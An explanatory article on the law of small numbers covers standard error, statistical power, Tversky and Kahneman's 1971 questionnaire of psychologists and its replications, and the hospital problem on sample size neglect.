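# The law of small numbers and the use of simulated sampling to correct it

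## Why small samples vary more than large ones

The law of small numbers is the mistaken belief that a small random sample resembles its population about as closely as a large one does. Small samples tend to differ more from their population, by an amount that can be calculated.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the belief in their 1971 paper, *Belief in the law of small numbers*, and argued that trained scientists hold it too. A few ideas from elementary statistics explain where it goes wrong.

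### Frequency distributions and sampling distributions

A population is the whole set of people, things or events that someone wants to know about, such as all the adult men in a country. A random sample is a part of the population chosen by chance alone. An investigator calculates a statistic from the sample, such as the mean height, and uses it to estimate the same figure for the population. The population's mean is fixed, but the sample's mean varies from one sample to another because each contains different men.

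Suppose an office measures the heights of 25 randomly chosen men every day. They come from a population with a mean height of 178 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. (The standard deviation measures how far individual values typically lie from the mean.) *Can we shift belief in the 'Law of Small Numbers'?* (Bishop, Thompson and Parker, 2022) uses these figures for simulated men. On a given day, the shortest man might be 158 cm tall and the tallest 198 cm. The spread of heights within that day's group is a frequency distribution.

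Now suppose the clerk records only the mean of each day's group. After a year, nearly all the recorded means lie between 174 and 182 cm. The spread of those means is a sampling distribution, which shows how a statistic varies across many samples of the same size. If the office measured 100 men a day instead of 25, the individual heights on any one day would be as scattered as before, but the daily means would vary less, with nearly all of them between about 176 and 180 cm.

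*Intuitions About Sample Size* (Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, 1997) uses an extreme case to distinguish a sample's frequency distribution from the sampling distribution of its mean. If the sample includes the entire population, its frequency distribution is the population's own, with all its short and tall men. But the sampling distribution is a single point, because every such sample has the same mean. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer think people handle questions about one sample much better than questions about many samples.

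Penn State's statistics lesson *Sampling Distributions* uses a population of six pumpkins, small enough to write out the whole sampling distribution by hand. Their mean weight is 14 pounds. The means of the 15 possible pairs range from 9.5 to 18 pounds, while the means of the six possible groups of five range only from 13 to 15. Both sets of means average exactly 14 pounds, so the means of small samples are more scattered but do not tend to be too high or too low.

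### The standard error

The standard deviation of a sampling distribution has a name of its own, the standard error. For a mean it is

σ/√n

where σ is the standard deviation of the population and n the number of draws in the sample. The formula holds when the draws are independent, or nearly so because the population is much larger than the sample. For the office it gives 10/√25 = 2 cm with 25 men a day and 10/√100 = 1 cm with 100.

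The square root comes from how chance errors add up. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variance of a sum of independent draws is the sum of their variances. If each draw has standard deviation σ, the total of n draws has variance nσ² and standard deviation σ√n. The standard deviation of the total grows more slowly than n because high and low draws partly cancel. Dividing the total by n gives the mean, which has standard deviation σ/√n.

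Small changes in the standard error can greatly change the probability of an unusual result. In another example from Penn State, boat engines have a mean power of 220 horsepower, as the maker states, with a standard deviation of 15. A tester will dispute the maker's figure if the sample mean is below 215. Even though the figure is correct, the tester has a 25% chance of getting a mean that low with four engines and a 0.043% chance with 100.

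A proportion is a mean too. Write 1 for each head and 0 for each tail, and the share of heads is the average of the ones and zeros. If p is the probability of a head, the standard error of the share is

√(p(1−p)/n)

For a fair coin, the standard error is about 16 percentage points in 10 tosses and 5 points in 100. A result of 70% heads is therefore little more than one standard error above the expected 50% in 10 tosses, but four standard errors above it in 100. The exact probabilities for 10 tosses in lecture slides from UC Santa Cruz (2017) add up to about 17% for seven or more heads. The chance of 70 or more heads in 100 tosses is about 0.004%. Someone who tossed a coin 10 times every day would see at least 70% heads on about 63 days a year. With 100 tosses a day, they would wait an average of about 70 years for one such day.

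The standard error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. *Estimating unknown parameters*, a textbook chapter from Portland Community College, uses a sample of 80 people, of whom 12, or 15%, smoke. The standard error is 4 percentage points. A sample of 320 would reduce it to 2 points, and a sample of 1,280 would reduce it to 1 point.

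Steven Tijms, a mathematics tutor, applies this to coin tosses in *The Mathematical Anatomy of the Gambler's Fallacy*, an article in the magazine Chance. He asked members of his choir how many tosses it would take for the share of heads to settle close to 50%, and most suggested several dozen. He himself counted the share as settled when it had a 95% probability of being between 48% and 52%.

| Tosses | Standard error of the share of heads | Probability of 48% to 52% heads |
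|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points | 25% |
| 100 | 5 points | 38% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | about 80% |
| 2,500 | 1 point | about 95% |

People who overlook the square root can lose money. *The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) credits the formula to the French mathematician Abraham de Moivre, who published it in 1730, and collects cases from before and after that date. From 1150, examiners in London tested new coins by weighing a batch of, say, 100 together. They let the permitted error grow in proportion to the number of coins, but the scatter of the total grows only with the square root of that number. For 100 coins the allowance was ten times as wide as it should have been, which left room for someone at the mint to pick out the heavy coins, melt them down and keep the surplus gold.

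Small American schools turn up unusually often among the best performers, and in the late 1990s the Gates Foundation began to support them on a large scale. Wainer and a colleague looked at fifth-grade reading scores from 1,662 schools in Pennsylvania. Six of the top 50 schools were among the 50 smallest, four times as many as expected if size and scores were unrelated. But nine of the bottom 50 were also among the 50 smallest. A school's pupils are not strictly a random sample, since families choose where to live, so chance may not explain the whole pattern. Still, σ/√n predicts a surplus of small schools at both ends, and a real advantage of small schools would not explain the surplus at the bottom.

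### The law of large numbers, and dilution

Tversky and Kahneman chose the name "law of small numbers" as a play on the law of large numbers, a theorem about samples that grow without limit. For independent draws from one population, the probability that the sample mean falls outside a given margin around the population mean, however narrow, approaches zero as the number of draws increases.

The law of large numbers does not give the likely error for a sample of any particular size, whether 10 or 10,000. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer therefore object to describing people in experiments as obeying or breaking the law, since every such experiment uses finite samples. The first reason to trust a larger finite sample more is the formula for the standard error. Chebyshev's inequality adds that the probability of a sample mean missing the population mean by ε or more is at most σ²/(nε²). This limit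 is often far too high. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, it is 6.25% for the share of heads missing 50% by 20 percentage points or more, while the true probability is below 0.01%. The central limit theorem gives a more precise result for large samples. The sampling distribution of the mean is then close to a normal (bell-shaped) curve, almost whatever the shape of the population, and about 95% of sample means lie within two standard errors of the population mean.

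Jacob Bernoulli, whose proof of the first version of the law of large numbers appeared in 1713, also worked out a finite case. He imagined an urn in which 60% of the draws are successes, and wanted odds of at least 1,000 to 1 that the observed share would fall between 58% and 62%. His method called for 25,550 draws. The normal curve gives about 6,500.

The law also concerns the proportion of heads, not their number. According to UC Santa Cruz, the typical gap between the number of heads and half the tosses is √n/2, which is 5 heads in 100 tosses and 50 heads in 10,000. The gap grows in number but shrinks from 5% to 0.5% of the tosses. Prof Matt, in *Nazis, oto-laryngologists, the King of Belgium and dinosaurs*, reports a real series of tosses by the mathematician John Kerrich. After 100 tosses, Kerrich was 6 heads short of half, at 44%. After 10,000, he was 67 heads over, at 50.67%.

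So the proportion can settle down without later results correcting earlier ones. Early deviations are "merely diluted", as Tversky and Kahneman put it. They give the example of a random sample of 50 children from a population with a mean IQ of 100, in which the first child tested has an IQ of 150. The other 49 children still have an expected mean of 100, so the expected mean for the whole sample is (150 + 49 × 100)/50, or 101. Many people expect it to be 100, as if the other children would make up for the first.

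The same arithmetic applies to coins. If the first ten tosses of a fair coin all come up heads, that is five more heads than expected, and the best forecast is that the surplus will still be five after further tosses. The expected share of heads is then 55% after 100 tosses in total and 50.5% after 1,000. Expecting extra tails to cancel the surplus is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely on the next toss.

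Runs are common. Tijms puts the probability of at least one run of five or more equal outcomes in 100 tosses at 97%. The longest run grows only with the logarithm of the number of tosses, from about 7 in 100 tosses to about 13 in 10,000. It therefore has less effect on the average as the number of tosses grows, and later tosses don't have to balance it out.

### Significance, effect size and power

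Researchers have to decide whether a difference in their data reflects a real effect or only random variation between samples. They call a result statistically significant when a result at least that extreme would be improbable if there were no real effect. The usual threshold is a probability of 5%.

Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a psychologist who offers infants two toys and finds that four of the first five prefer the same one. This result is far from statistically significant, although it looks like early evidence of a preference. If infants had no preference, a split of four to one or five to nil would still occur in 12 of the 32 equally likely patterns, or 3/8 of the time.

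With enough people, even a trivial difference will be statistically significant, so significance does not measure how large an effect is. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, lists the belief that significance implies a large or meaningful effect as a common error, even among people with advanced training.

Researchers comparing two groups often measure the size of the difference with Cohen's d, which is the difference between the group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If heights have a standard deviation of 10 cm, a difference of 3 cm gives d = 0.3. The psychologist Jacob Cohen set benchmarks of 0.2 for a small effect, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.8 for a large one. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* warns that these values are arbitrary and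 that a small d can matter a great deal, for instance in preventing suicide.

Power is the probability that a study gets a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. It depends on the standard error, and therefore on the sample size. Bishop and colleagues regard an effect of d = 0.3 as fairly typical of psychology, biomedicine and education. For an effect of that size, a test that looks for a difference in only one direction has a power of about 16% with 10 people in each group, so about five studies in six would miss the effect. Power is about 60% with 80 people in each group and 98% with 320.

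Tversky and Kahneman describe a seemingly careful researcher who expects a correlation of 0.35, finds that a correlation of that size would be significant with 33 people, and tests 33. Even if the true correlation is 0.35, the correlation in the sample is about as likely to fall below 0.35 as above it, so the power is only about one half.

### What a test of training has to show

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that statistics students might learn the effect of sample size by drawing repeated samples and watching the results, but were "far from certain" that this would work. Students doing well at the end of a lesson would not be enough to show that it does.

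People should improve on the task they practised, but that may mean only that they have learned the task. Training should also be tested for transfer, which is improvement on problems that differ from those used in training. A student who has watched coin tosses on a screen shows transfer if she then becomes suspicious of a league table with small schools at the top. People can improve on the practised task without showing transfer. Bishop and colleagues trained 100 people to judge from growing samples whether two groups really differed, and they got better at it, but their answers to a separate quiz on sample size did not improve.

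Retention is improvement that remains when people are retested after a delay. A test given minutes after a lesson cannot measure it, because the examples are still fresh. The delayed test also needs new questions, or people may remember their earlier answers.

Finally, the trained group needs an untrained group for comparison, preferably with people assigned at random. People often do better the second time they take a test because they know what to expect. Students on a statistics course are also learning from their teacher. And if the experimenters picked people for their low scores, some of those scores were low by bad luck and will rise without any training. All of these influences can also affect an untrained group that takes the same tests at the same times, including the delayed one, so the effect of training is the difference between the two groups' gains. Bishop and colleagues had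 no such group, so a rise in quiz scores would have been hard to explain. The lack of any rise is easier to interpret, since practice with the quiz should if anything have raised the scores.

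## The 1971 questionnaire on what psychologists expect of small samples

Tversky and Kahneman got most of their evidence by asking psychologists to guess the results of imaginary studies. They gave out the questionnaire at a meeting of the Mathematical Psychology Group and at a general session of the American Psychological Association. Most respondents expected far too much of small samples, and the mathematical psychologists gave practically the same answers as the others.

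### The two claims

Tversky and Kahneman first claim that people believe in the law of small numbers, meaning that they expect every sample to resemble its population. The two reason that if this is so, people also expect two small samples from the same population to resemble each other more closely than such samples usually do.

They also claim that people expect chance to correct itself, as in the gambler's fallacy. When people make up a series of coin tosses, for instance, they keep the share of heads in each short stretch closer to half than it would be with a real coin.

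Both beliefs lead people to expect too little variation between samples, so either one can often explain a wrong answer. In the IQ example, someone might expect a mean of 100 instead of 101 because they think low scores will make up for the first child's 150, or because they think a sample of a city's children should have the city's mean. Tversky and Kahneman report that a "surprisingly large number of people" expected 100, but they don't say how many.

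### The chance of repeating a significant result

The paper opens with a hypothetical experiment in which the reader has tested 20 subjects and confirmed a theory, with z = 2.23. (z is the number of standard errors between the result and zero, and a z beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level.) The reader now tests 10 more subjects. What is the probability that these 10, analyzed separately, will give a significant result in a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction?

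The median answer was 85%. Only 9 of the 84 respondents gave a figure between 40% and 60%, although a reasonable answer is about 48%.

Tversky and Kahneman calculate the probability in two ways. The simpler way assumes that the true effect is exactly as large as the one in the first experiment. If m is the mean effect and σ the standard deviation, then

z = m/(σ/√n) = (m/σ)√n

With the same m and σ but half as many subjects, z shrinks by a factor of √2:

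2.23/√2 ≈ 1.58

The expected z for the 10 new subjects is 1.58, just below the one-tailed significance threshold of 1.645. The actual z will vary around 1.58 with a standard deviation of 1, so it has a 47.3% chance of passing the threshold.

But the first experiment was itself only a sample, and the true effect may be larger or smaller than the one it found. A Bayesian calculation allows for this by starting from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each size of effect was before the experiment. If the prior is uniform, meaning that all sizes were equally plausible, the true effect after the experiment has a normal distribution around the observed one, with a standard deviation equal to the first experiment's standard error. This is 1/√2 of the second experiment's standard error, so the variance in those units is 0.5. Random variation in the new sample adds a variance of 1.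 The new z therefore varies around 1.58 with a standard deviation of √1.5, or about 1.22, and has a 47.8% chance of passing 1.645.

The two answers are close because the threshold lies almost at the centre of both distributions. A prior weighted towards no effect, which is often appropriate for a new theory, would give a lower figure. On the simpler calculation, even a repeat with 20 subjects would succeed only 72% of the time. The respondents' 85% would be about right for a repeat with 29 subjects.

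### How respondents judged replications

Another question concerned a doctoral student who has finished a difficult experiment on 40 animals. He has analysed many variables, mostly without clear results, but one comparison gives a surprising and highly significant t of 2.70. (A t value is much like z, but it allows for estimating the standard deviation from the sample.) Of 75 respondents, 66 advised him to replicate the study before publishing, which is sensible because one striking result among many comparisons may be due to chance. The median recommendation for the replication was 20 animals.

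With 20 animals, an effect of exactly the same size would give t = 1.88, and the student's chance of a significant result would be only slightly above one half. Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated this advice, and their next question supposed that the student had followed it. His second experiment gives t = 1.24, in the same direction as before but not significant. The respondents chose between four recommendations:

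| What the student should do now | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Pool the results and publish the conclusion as fact | 0 |
| Report the results as a tentative finding | 26 |
| Run another group of animals (median 20) | 21 |
| Try to find an explanation for the difference between the two groups | 30 |

Tversky and Kahneman call the most popular choice "indefensible". The effect in the second group is two-thirds as large as in the first, and a test of the difference between the groups gives t = 0.53, far from significant. Anyone looking for a cause is therefore probably trying to explain noise. Pooling the two groups would give a t of about 2.9, so the second experiment slightly strengthens the case for the effect. The 30 respondents who made this choice, however, had no option to attribute the difference to chance.

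A student who wants a convincing replication may need more animals than he started with. If the first result was accurate and he will accept only a 10% risk of failure, he needs about 50 animals. If the first t had been 2.20, he would need about 75.

Respondents also had to judge when a replication had failed. In the scenario, one investigator has tested 15 subjects and reported t = 2.46 for a result the respondent finds implausible. Another repeats the procedure with 15 subjects and gets a smaller, nonsignificant t in the same direction. Respondents gave the highest t in the second study that they would call a failure to replicate. Most counted 1.70 as a failure, yet pooling studies with t values of 2.46 and 1.70 gives a t of about 3.00. Data from the second 15 subjects therefore reduced confidence in the result when treated as a separate study, though the same data would have increased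 it as part of the original study.

Psychologists still give weight to the number of significant results. *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?* (2023) describes two experiments in which researchers assessed a set of four replications and tended to believe the theory more when more of the replications were significant. That is reasonable up to a point, but a simple count would score t values of 2.46 and 1.70 as one success and one failure.

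The most extreme answers came from a question about correlations. In it, a researcher has measured 20 variables on 100 people, which gives 190 correlations between pairs of variables. Of these, 27 are significant at the 5% level, and their average size is 0.31. Respondents estimated how many of the 27 would be significant again in an exact replication with 40 people.

With 40 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.31 to be significant. If every correlation came out the same as before, only about 13 or 14 of the 27 would be significant again. But the researcher picked these 27 because they were large, and some were large partly by luck, so most will be smaller the second time. (Chance alone would make about 9 or 10 of 190 correlations significant at the 5% level.) Tversky and Kahneman call 8 to 10 a generous estimate of how many of the 27 would be significant again. The psychologists'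 median answer was 18, which is more than would remain significant among 40 people picked at random from the original 100.

### The believer's habits, and a possible remedy

From these answers, Tversky and Kahneman describe four habits of a scientist who believes in the law of small numbers:

1. He stakes his hypotheses on small samples without realising how poor the odds are, because he overestimates power.
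2. He trusts early trends, such as the first few subjects' results, and expects the pattern of significant findings to be stable.
3. He expects significant results to replicate too often, and underestimates the width of confidence intervals (the ranges of values that are reasonably compatible with the data).
4. He seldom puts an unexpected result down to sampling variation, because he can find a cause for any discrepancy.

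Scientists keep believing in the law of small numbers because they find causes for differences between samples. A scientist could learn from each disappointing replication how much samples vary, but instead he decides that the second group of animals was older or that the laboratory was noisier. Tversky and Kahneman therefore did not expect research experience to help much.

Tversky and Kahneman wanted an experience that leaves "neither motive nor opportunity for spurious explanation". Drawing repeated samples in a statistics course fits this description, since the student has no theory to defend and only chance makes one sample differ from the next. But they doubted that it would work, because related biases survive a great deal of contrary evidence. The gambler's fallacy, for example, can persist in roulette players who have watched thousands of independent spins.

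Even if people cannot unlearn the belief, they can take precautions against it. Tversky and Kahneman recommended warning students about their intuitions and, above all, replacing intuition with calculation. Researchers should calculate power before every study, and would often find that the study was not worth running without four times as many subjects. They should also report effect sizes and confidence intervals. The effect size in one study is a reasonable estimate of the effect size in a replication, whatever the sample size, but the significance level of a replication depends heavily on its sample size.

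### How far the answers support the claims

Tversky and Kahneman made "no claims for the representativeness" of their two audiences, which consisted of whoever came to the meetings and agreed to reply. They give medians for most questions, but say little about the spread of the answers and nothing about who the respondents were. The errors in the main medians are so large that a somewhat different audience would probably have made them too. Extending the findings to everyone is harder to justify. They attribute the same wrong intuitions to "naive subjects" and trained scientists, but most of their questions make sense only to people who know what a significance test is.

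The questionnaire also does not establish what causes the errors. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* describes a common "replication fallacy", in which people take a significant result as a sign that the next study will probably be significant too. Someone with this misunderstanding could answer 85% without any particular belief about how closely samples resemble populations. The answers to the question about the 27 correlations suggest this explanation. Tversky and Kahneman concede that even belief in the law of small numbers cannot explain an answer of 18, and conclude that people expect significance itself to repeat, with little regard for sample size.

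Tversky and Kahneman argue more convincingly that the errors are not wishful thinking. Wishful thinking could explain why a researcher trusts a small study that supports his theory, but his faith in small samples also leads him to accept a failed replication too readily, against his wishes.

Each question used only one set of sample sizes, so the answers cannot show whether respondents would have answered differently for larger studies. More recent surveys suggest that psychologists do pay attention to sample size when it is pointed out to them. *Challenging the N-Heuristic* (2024) reports that 215 psychological scientists rated a large sample as the most important of nine possible signs that a finding will replicate. In an experiment in *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* (2026), people with doctorates rated their confidence in findings at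 an average of about 70 for large samples and 43 for small ones. These respondents knew that larger samples are better, but neither result shows that they could say how much better, as the 1971 questions required.

### A replication with lay people

In 2023 Hong and Feldman proposed to put seven of the 1971 problems to lay people. Peer Community in Registered Reports, which reviews studies before researchers collect data, accepted the plan on 19 June. In *Should we believe in the "belief in the law of small numbers?"*, the editor, Moin Syed (2023), called the original paper "shockingly sparse" on its method, sample and findings, and knew of no earlier replication. In *Stage 1 Review*, a reviewer, Kariyushi Rao (2023), noted that Tversky and Kahneman often fail to state the correct answer directly. Hong and Feldman had to infer some answers before they could measure errors.

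They planned to recruit American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. One group would see roughly the original sample sizes, a second would see them multiplied by 10, and a third would see them multiplied by 100. In the opening question, for example, an experiment on 20 people and a repeat with 10 would become 200 and 100 for the second group, and 2,000 and 1,000 for the third. If people ignore sample size, the three groups should give similar answers.

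Lay people could not answer the original questions, so Hong and Feldman reworded them and dropped the one about t = 1.70, which was too hard to explain. In *Reply to PCIRR decision letter #410*, they classify the study as a "far" replication, meaning it differs a good deal from the original. Rao warned that even the new wording contained terms lay readers would not understand, and that its explanations of significance were wrong.

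Multiplying all the sample sizes also makes some comparisons hard to interpret. Suppose the first study gives z = 2.23 whatever its size. Halving the sample then reduces the expected z to 1.58, whether the numbers are 20 and 10 or 2,000 and 1,000, so the correct answer stays at about 48%. The correct answer rises with the larger samples only if the effect size stays the same. People who give the same answer in all three groups are therefore not necessarily ignoring sample size.

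The IQ question has a different problem. In the version that Rao reviewed, the single child with an IQ of 150 became 10 or 100 children averaging 150. Rao suspected that these cases were not equally likely, and in fact their probabilities differ enormously. IQ scores usually have a standard deviation of 15, so the mean of 100 random children has a standard error of 1.5, and an average of 150 would be more than 30 standard errors above 100. A sensible person would stop believing that the city's mean was 100. In the reviews that Syed published with his decision, Romain Espinosa added that answering 100 instead of 101 is hardly wrong, and suggested testing smaller samples as well.

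Hong and Feldman planned to collect their data in June 2023 for a master's thesis. They do not appear to have published the results.

### Low power in published research

If researchers overestimate the power of small studies, they will run many studies that have little chance of success. Jacob Cohen had already found this in 1962, when he went through all the statistical analyses in one volume of the Journal of Abnormal and Social Psychology. As Tversky and Kahneman report, average power was 18% for small effects, 48% for medium effects and 83% for large ones. (Cohen's benchmarks at the time were 0.25, 0.5 and 1 standard deviation.)

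Tversky and Kahneman point out that 48% is about what we would expect if psychologists assumed a medium effect and chose just enough people to make such an effect significant. This is consistent with their account but doesn't prove it, since researchers also keep samples small to save time and money.

Significance tests give some protection against claiming an effect that does not exist, but Tversky and Kahneman saw no comparable safeguard against missing a real one. Low power also makes published positive results less reliable. Suppose that researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. At the 5% level, about 45 of the 900 false hypotheses will give significant results. With 80% power, 80 of the true ones will too, so 36% of the significant results will be false. If power is only 18%, just 18 of the true ones will, and the false share rises to 71%.

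Cohen's warning had no visible effect on the journal he had studied. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (1989), in *Do studies of statistical power have an effect on the power of studies?*, found that median power for a medium effect fell from 46% in 1960 to 37% in 1984. They attribute the fall to stricter significance thresholds, which researchers had begun to use when running several tests at once. Only 2 of 64 experiments mentioned power, and none estimated it. Researchers generally took a nonsignificant result as confirmation that there was no effect, although many of the studies would probably have missed a real effect. Cohen (1992), in *A Power Primer*, noted that these decades had produced many articles on power analysis and more than a dozen computer programs for it.

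Dorothy Bishop, who later helped to build a game for training researchers, said in her 2019 lecture *The psychology of experimental psychologists* that people who run clinical trials now widely accept the need for adequate power, but many psychologists seem not to believe the advice. When a statistician tells them how many participants they need, they go through something like the stages of grief and may never reach acceptance. Bishop describes her evidence as anecdotal. *How to Produce, Identify, and Motivate Robust Psychological Science* (2024) also criticizes psychologists for not acting as if small samples give uncertain estimates.

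Kahneman himself made this mistake. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he devoted a chapter to priming, the idea that a word or an object can influence what people do without their noticing, and told readers that "disbelief is not an option". One study he described had only 30 participants. It found that students who had worked with words associated with old age walked more slowly down a corridor afterwards.

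In *Reconstruction of a Train Wreck* (2017), Schimmack, Heene and Kesavan examined 31 results from the articles cited in that chapter and used each one to estimate the study's power. The median estimate was 57%, yet all 31 results were significant. If each study had 57% power, about 18 should have been significant, and the chance of all 31 being significant would be less than one in 30 million. Researchers probably left failed studies unpublished or tried different analyses until one gave a significant result. Selecting significant results also inflates the estimates of power, so the true median was probably below 57%.

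Kahneman replied in a comment on their blog in February 2017. He later confirmed his authorship to Retraction Watch for its article *I placed too much faith in underpowered studies*. He accepted the main conclusion and saw "a special irony" in his mistake, since his first paper with Tversky had been about exactly this error. He had known that the samples were small and that no single study was conclusive, but the agreement among so many laboratories had persuaded him. He now saw that this agreement should have made him suspicious, because studies with low power must sometimes fail even when the effect is real. He still believed that actions can be primed, but no longer that the effects were as large and robust as his chapter had suggested.

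The statistician Andrew Gelman (2025), in *"Belief in the law of small numbers" as a way to understand the continuing appeal of junk science*, sees the same expectation among scientists in general, who think all the evidence should point the same way. Someone who expects nearly every replication of a true effect to succeed, as the respondents did in 1971, will not find an unbroken run of successes strange. Kahneman had helped write the warning against this, but said he had "failed to internalize its message". If he had estimated the studies' power, as he and Tversky had recommended, he would have seen that such a run was implausible.

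## The hospital problem and the questions in which people do use sample size

In 1972 Kahneman and Tversky published a problem that asks, in everyday terms, whether a small sample or a large one is more likely to give an unusual result. None of the 1971 questions had asked this directly. The problem has become a standard test of sample size neglect, the failure to allow for how much less results vary in large samples than in small ones.

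### The problem and its answer

A town has two hospitals, a larger one with about 45 births a day and a smaller one with about 15. About half of all babies are boys, but the exact percentage varies from day to day. For a year, each hospital records the days on which more than 60% of its babies are boys. Participants say whether the larger hospital will record more such days, the smaller one will, or the two will record about the same number (within 5% of each other).

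The smaller hospital will record more than twice as many days on which over 60% of the babies born are boys. If each baby is equally likely to be a boy or a girl, there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, equally likely sequences of 15 births. More than 60% boys means at least 10 of the 15, and 4,944 of the sequences (15%) have that many. In the larger hospital, at least 28 of the 45 babies have to be boys, which has a probability of 7%. Over a year, the smaller hospital can expect about 55 such days and the larger one about 25.

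The difference follows from the standard error of the share of boys, which is 13 percentage points with 15 births and 7.5 points with 45. A share of 60% is less than one standard error above the expected 50% in the smaller hospital, but 1.3 standard errors above it in the larger one. The larger hospital would record more days above 60% than the smaller one in fewer than one year in a thousand.

### The original answers and the explanation by representativeness

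Few people chose the smaller hospital. Cresswell and Speelman (2020) report in *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?* that 28 of Kahneman and Tversky's 50 participants answered "about the same", 12 chose the larger hospital and 10 the smaller. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman reported that 53 of 95 undergraduates answered "about the same" and 21 chose each hospital, so even the students who thought size mattered did no better than chance.

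Kahneman and Tversky also asked people to estimate whole sampling distributions. Participants judged how likely the average height of a random group of men was to take various values, and they gave the same distribution for groups of 10, 100 and 1,000. For example, they thought an average above 6 feet (183 cm) was equally likely in all three. For the simulated men that Bishop and colleagues used (mean 178 cm, standard deviation 10 cm), the probability of such an average is about 6% for groups of 10 and less than one in a million for groups of 100.

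The result was similar for births. People estimated a probability of about 15% that between 55% and 65% of babies would be boys, whether there were 10 births or 1,000. The correct figures are 21% for 10 births and less than 0.1% for 1,000.

Kahneman and Tversky explained these answers by representativeness, which means judging how probable something is by how much it resembles its source or category. People asked about an average height of 6 feet compare it with the population average. The gap is the same for 10 men as for 1,000, so the probability seems the same. Similarly, in the hospital problem, 60% is equally close to 50% in both hospitals.

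Tversky and Kahneman give another example, in which sample size affects how strongly a result supports a conclusion. An urn contains red and white balls, two-thirds of one colour and one-third of the other. One person draws 5 balls and gets 4 red and 1 white. A second person draws 20 and gets 12 red and 8 white. Which of them should be more confident that most of the balls in the urn are red?

Most people choose the first person, whose sample is 80% red, compared with 60% for the second. But if a red majority and a white majority were equally likely beforehand, each red ball doubles the odds of a red majority and each white ball halves them, so the odds depend only on how many more red balls than white were drawn. The first person drew three more, for odds of 2³, or 8 to 1, and the second drew four more, for odds of 16 to 1. People go by the proportion and give too little weight to the size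 of the sample.

Tversky and Kahneman concluded that the effect of sample size is "evidently not part of people's repertoire of intuitions". They later explained in *On the study of statistical intuitions* (1982) that a rule belongs to this repertoire if people actually apply it. People can find a fact intuitive in a different sense, because it fits their ordinary picture of the world, as when they agree that a lottery with more tickets gives each ticket a smaller chance. They could therefore agree, when told, that small samples vary more and still not use this knowledge in the hospital problem.

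### Later tests of the problem

In 2024 Mayiwar and colleagues published the first direct replication of the highly influential 1972 paper, testing nine of its problems. They registered their plan in advance, recruited 623 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and found the original result in eight of the nine problems.

In *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* (2021), Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues gave the hospital problem to a larger sample of 2,643 pupils in Luxembourg, most of them about 16 years old. Only 10% solved it, although a third would have done so by guessing among the three answers. Success was barely correlated with scores on a mathematics test (0.09) and had zero correlation with reading scores.

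Cresswell and Speelman compared five groups at an Australian university, from first-year students with weak school mathematics to research academics in the mathematical sciences. The groups did not differ significantly on the hospital problem. However, the three first-year groups had only 123 students in total and the second-year group had 44, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

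The low scores don't explain why people prefer a wrong answer. Rubel (2009) gave a version of the problem to 173 pupils in grades 5 to 11, and 72% answered "about the same". Most of these pupils explained that the ratios or percentages were equal, which fits the representativeness account. *The Equiprobability Bias from a Mathematical and Psychological Perspective* treats the same answer as a sign of a more general tendency to think that the outcomes of any random process are equally likely, even when the process combines many births or dice. People with this bias might answer "equally likely" without comparing the percentages.

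Neither explanation accounts for why scores vary so much between studies. Bruckmaier and colleagues note that published rates of correct answers range from 0% to 85%. More people solve the problem when the hospitals differ more in size, when the imbalance is extreme (for instance, all the babies are boys), and when the larger hospital comes first in the list of answers. According to Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, Kahneman and Tversky had already suggested in 1982 that clear wording and extreme results might make people attend to sample size, though possibly for the wrong reasons.

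### One day or a whole year

Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer attributed much of the conflict to a difference in the questions. Jacob Bernoulli had written that "even the stupidest man" knows by instinct that more observations give a surer conclusion. Some psychologists agreed, including Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder, who let children watch balls fall through a funnel into a box with two equal compartments. From the age of 11 or 12, children understood that a large number of balls was more likely than a small number to divide evenly.

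Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer use the term "empirical law of large numbers" for the instinct Bernoulli described, the common-sense belief that a larger sample generally gives a more accurate estimate. They argue that this belief is enough to answer a question about one sample of each size, but not a question about how the results of many samples are spread.

Evans and Dusoir (1977) had already written a version of the hospital problem that asks which hospital is more likely to have more than 60% boys on one day, instead of asking about a year of records. They meant only to simplify the problem, but Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer consider the result a different kind of problem. Someone who believes that the larger hospital's percentage is probably closer to 50% can infer that a percentage above 60% is more likely in the smaller one. The original version asks about the sampling distribution of 365 daily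 percentages, and someone can hold that belief without knowing how the spread of this distribution depends on the number of births.

Pollatsek and Boyce (1990) used a similar pair of questions about young men who register for military service at two post offices. Post office A registers 25 men a day and B registers 100. The national average height is 5 feet 9 inches. In one question, participants judge which post office's average height yesterday was closer to the national average. In the other, they judge which post office recorded more days in a year with an average of 6 feet or more. For both questions, they can also answer that there is no reason to expect a difference.

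Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer collected 35 studies from eight articles, all with three possible answers and two sample sizes. In 29 studies, the question concerned many samples, and the median share of correct answers was 33% (range 7% to 59%). In the other six, the question concerned one sample of each size, and the median was 76% (range 56% to 87%).

Most of these studies were not designed to compare the two kinds of question, and they differed in other ways too. The exception was an unpublished 1994 study by Sedlmeier, whose results were almost the same as the medians. Evans and Dusoir also tested both kinds, but offered only two answers, the larger hospital and the smaller one.

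| Results | Possible answers | Correct, many samples | Correct, one sample of each size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medians in the review by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer | 3 | 33% | 76% |
| Sedlmeier's study of 1994 | 3 | 32% | 75% |
| Evans and Dusoir | 2 | 55% and 70% | 85% and 85% |

People were not guessing at random, although random guessing would also give a median of 33%. In the original study and in Luxembourg, they did worse than chance.

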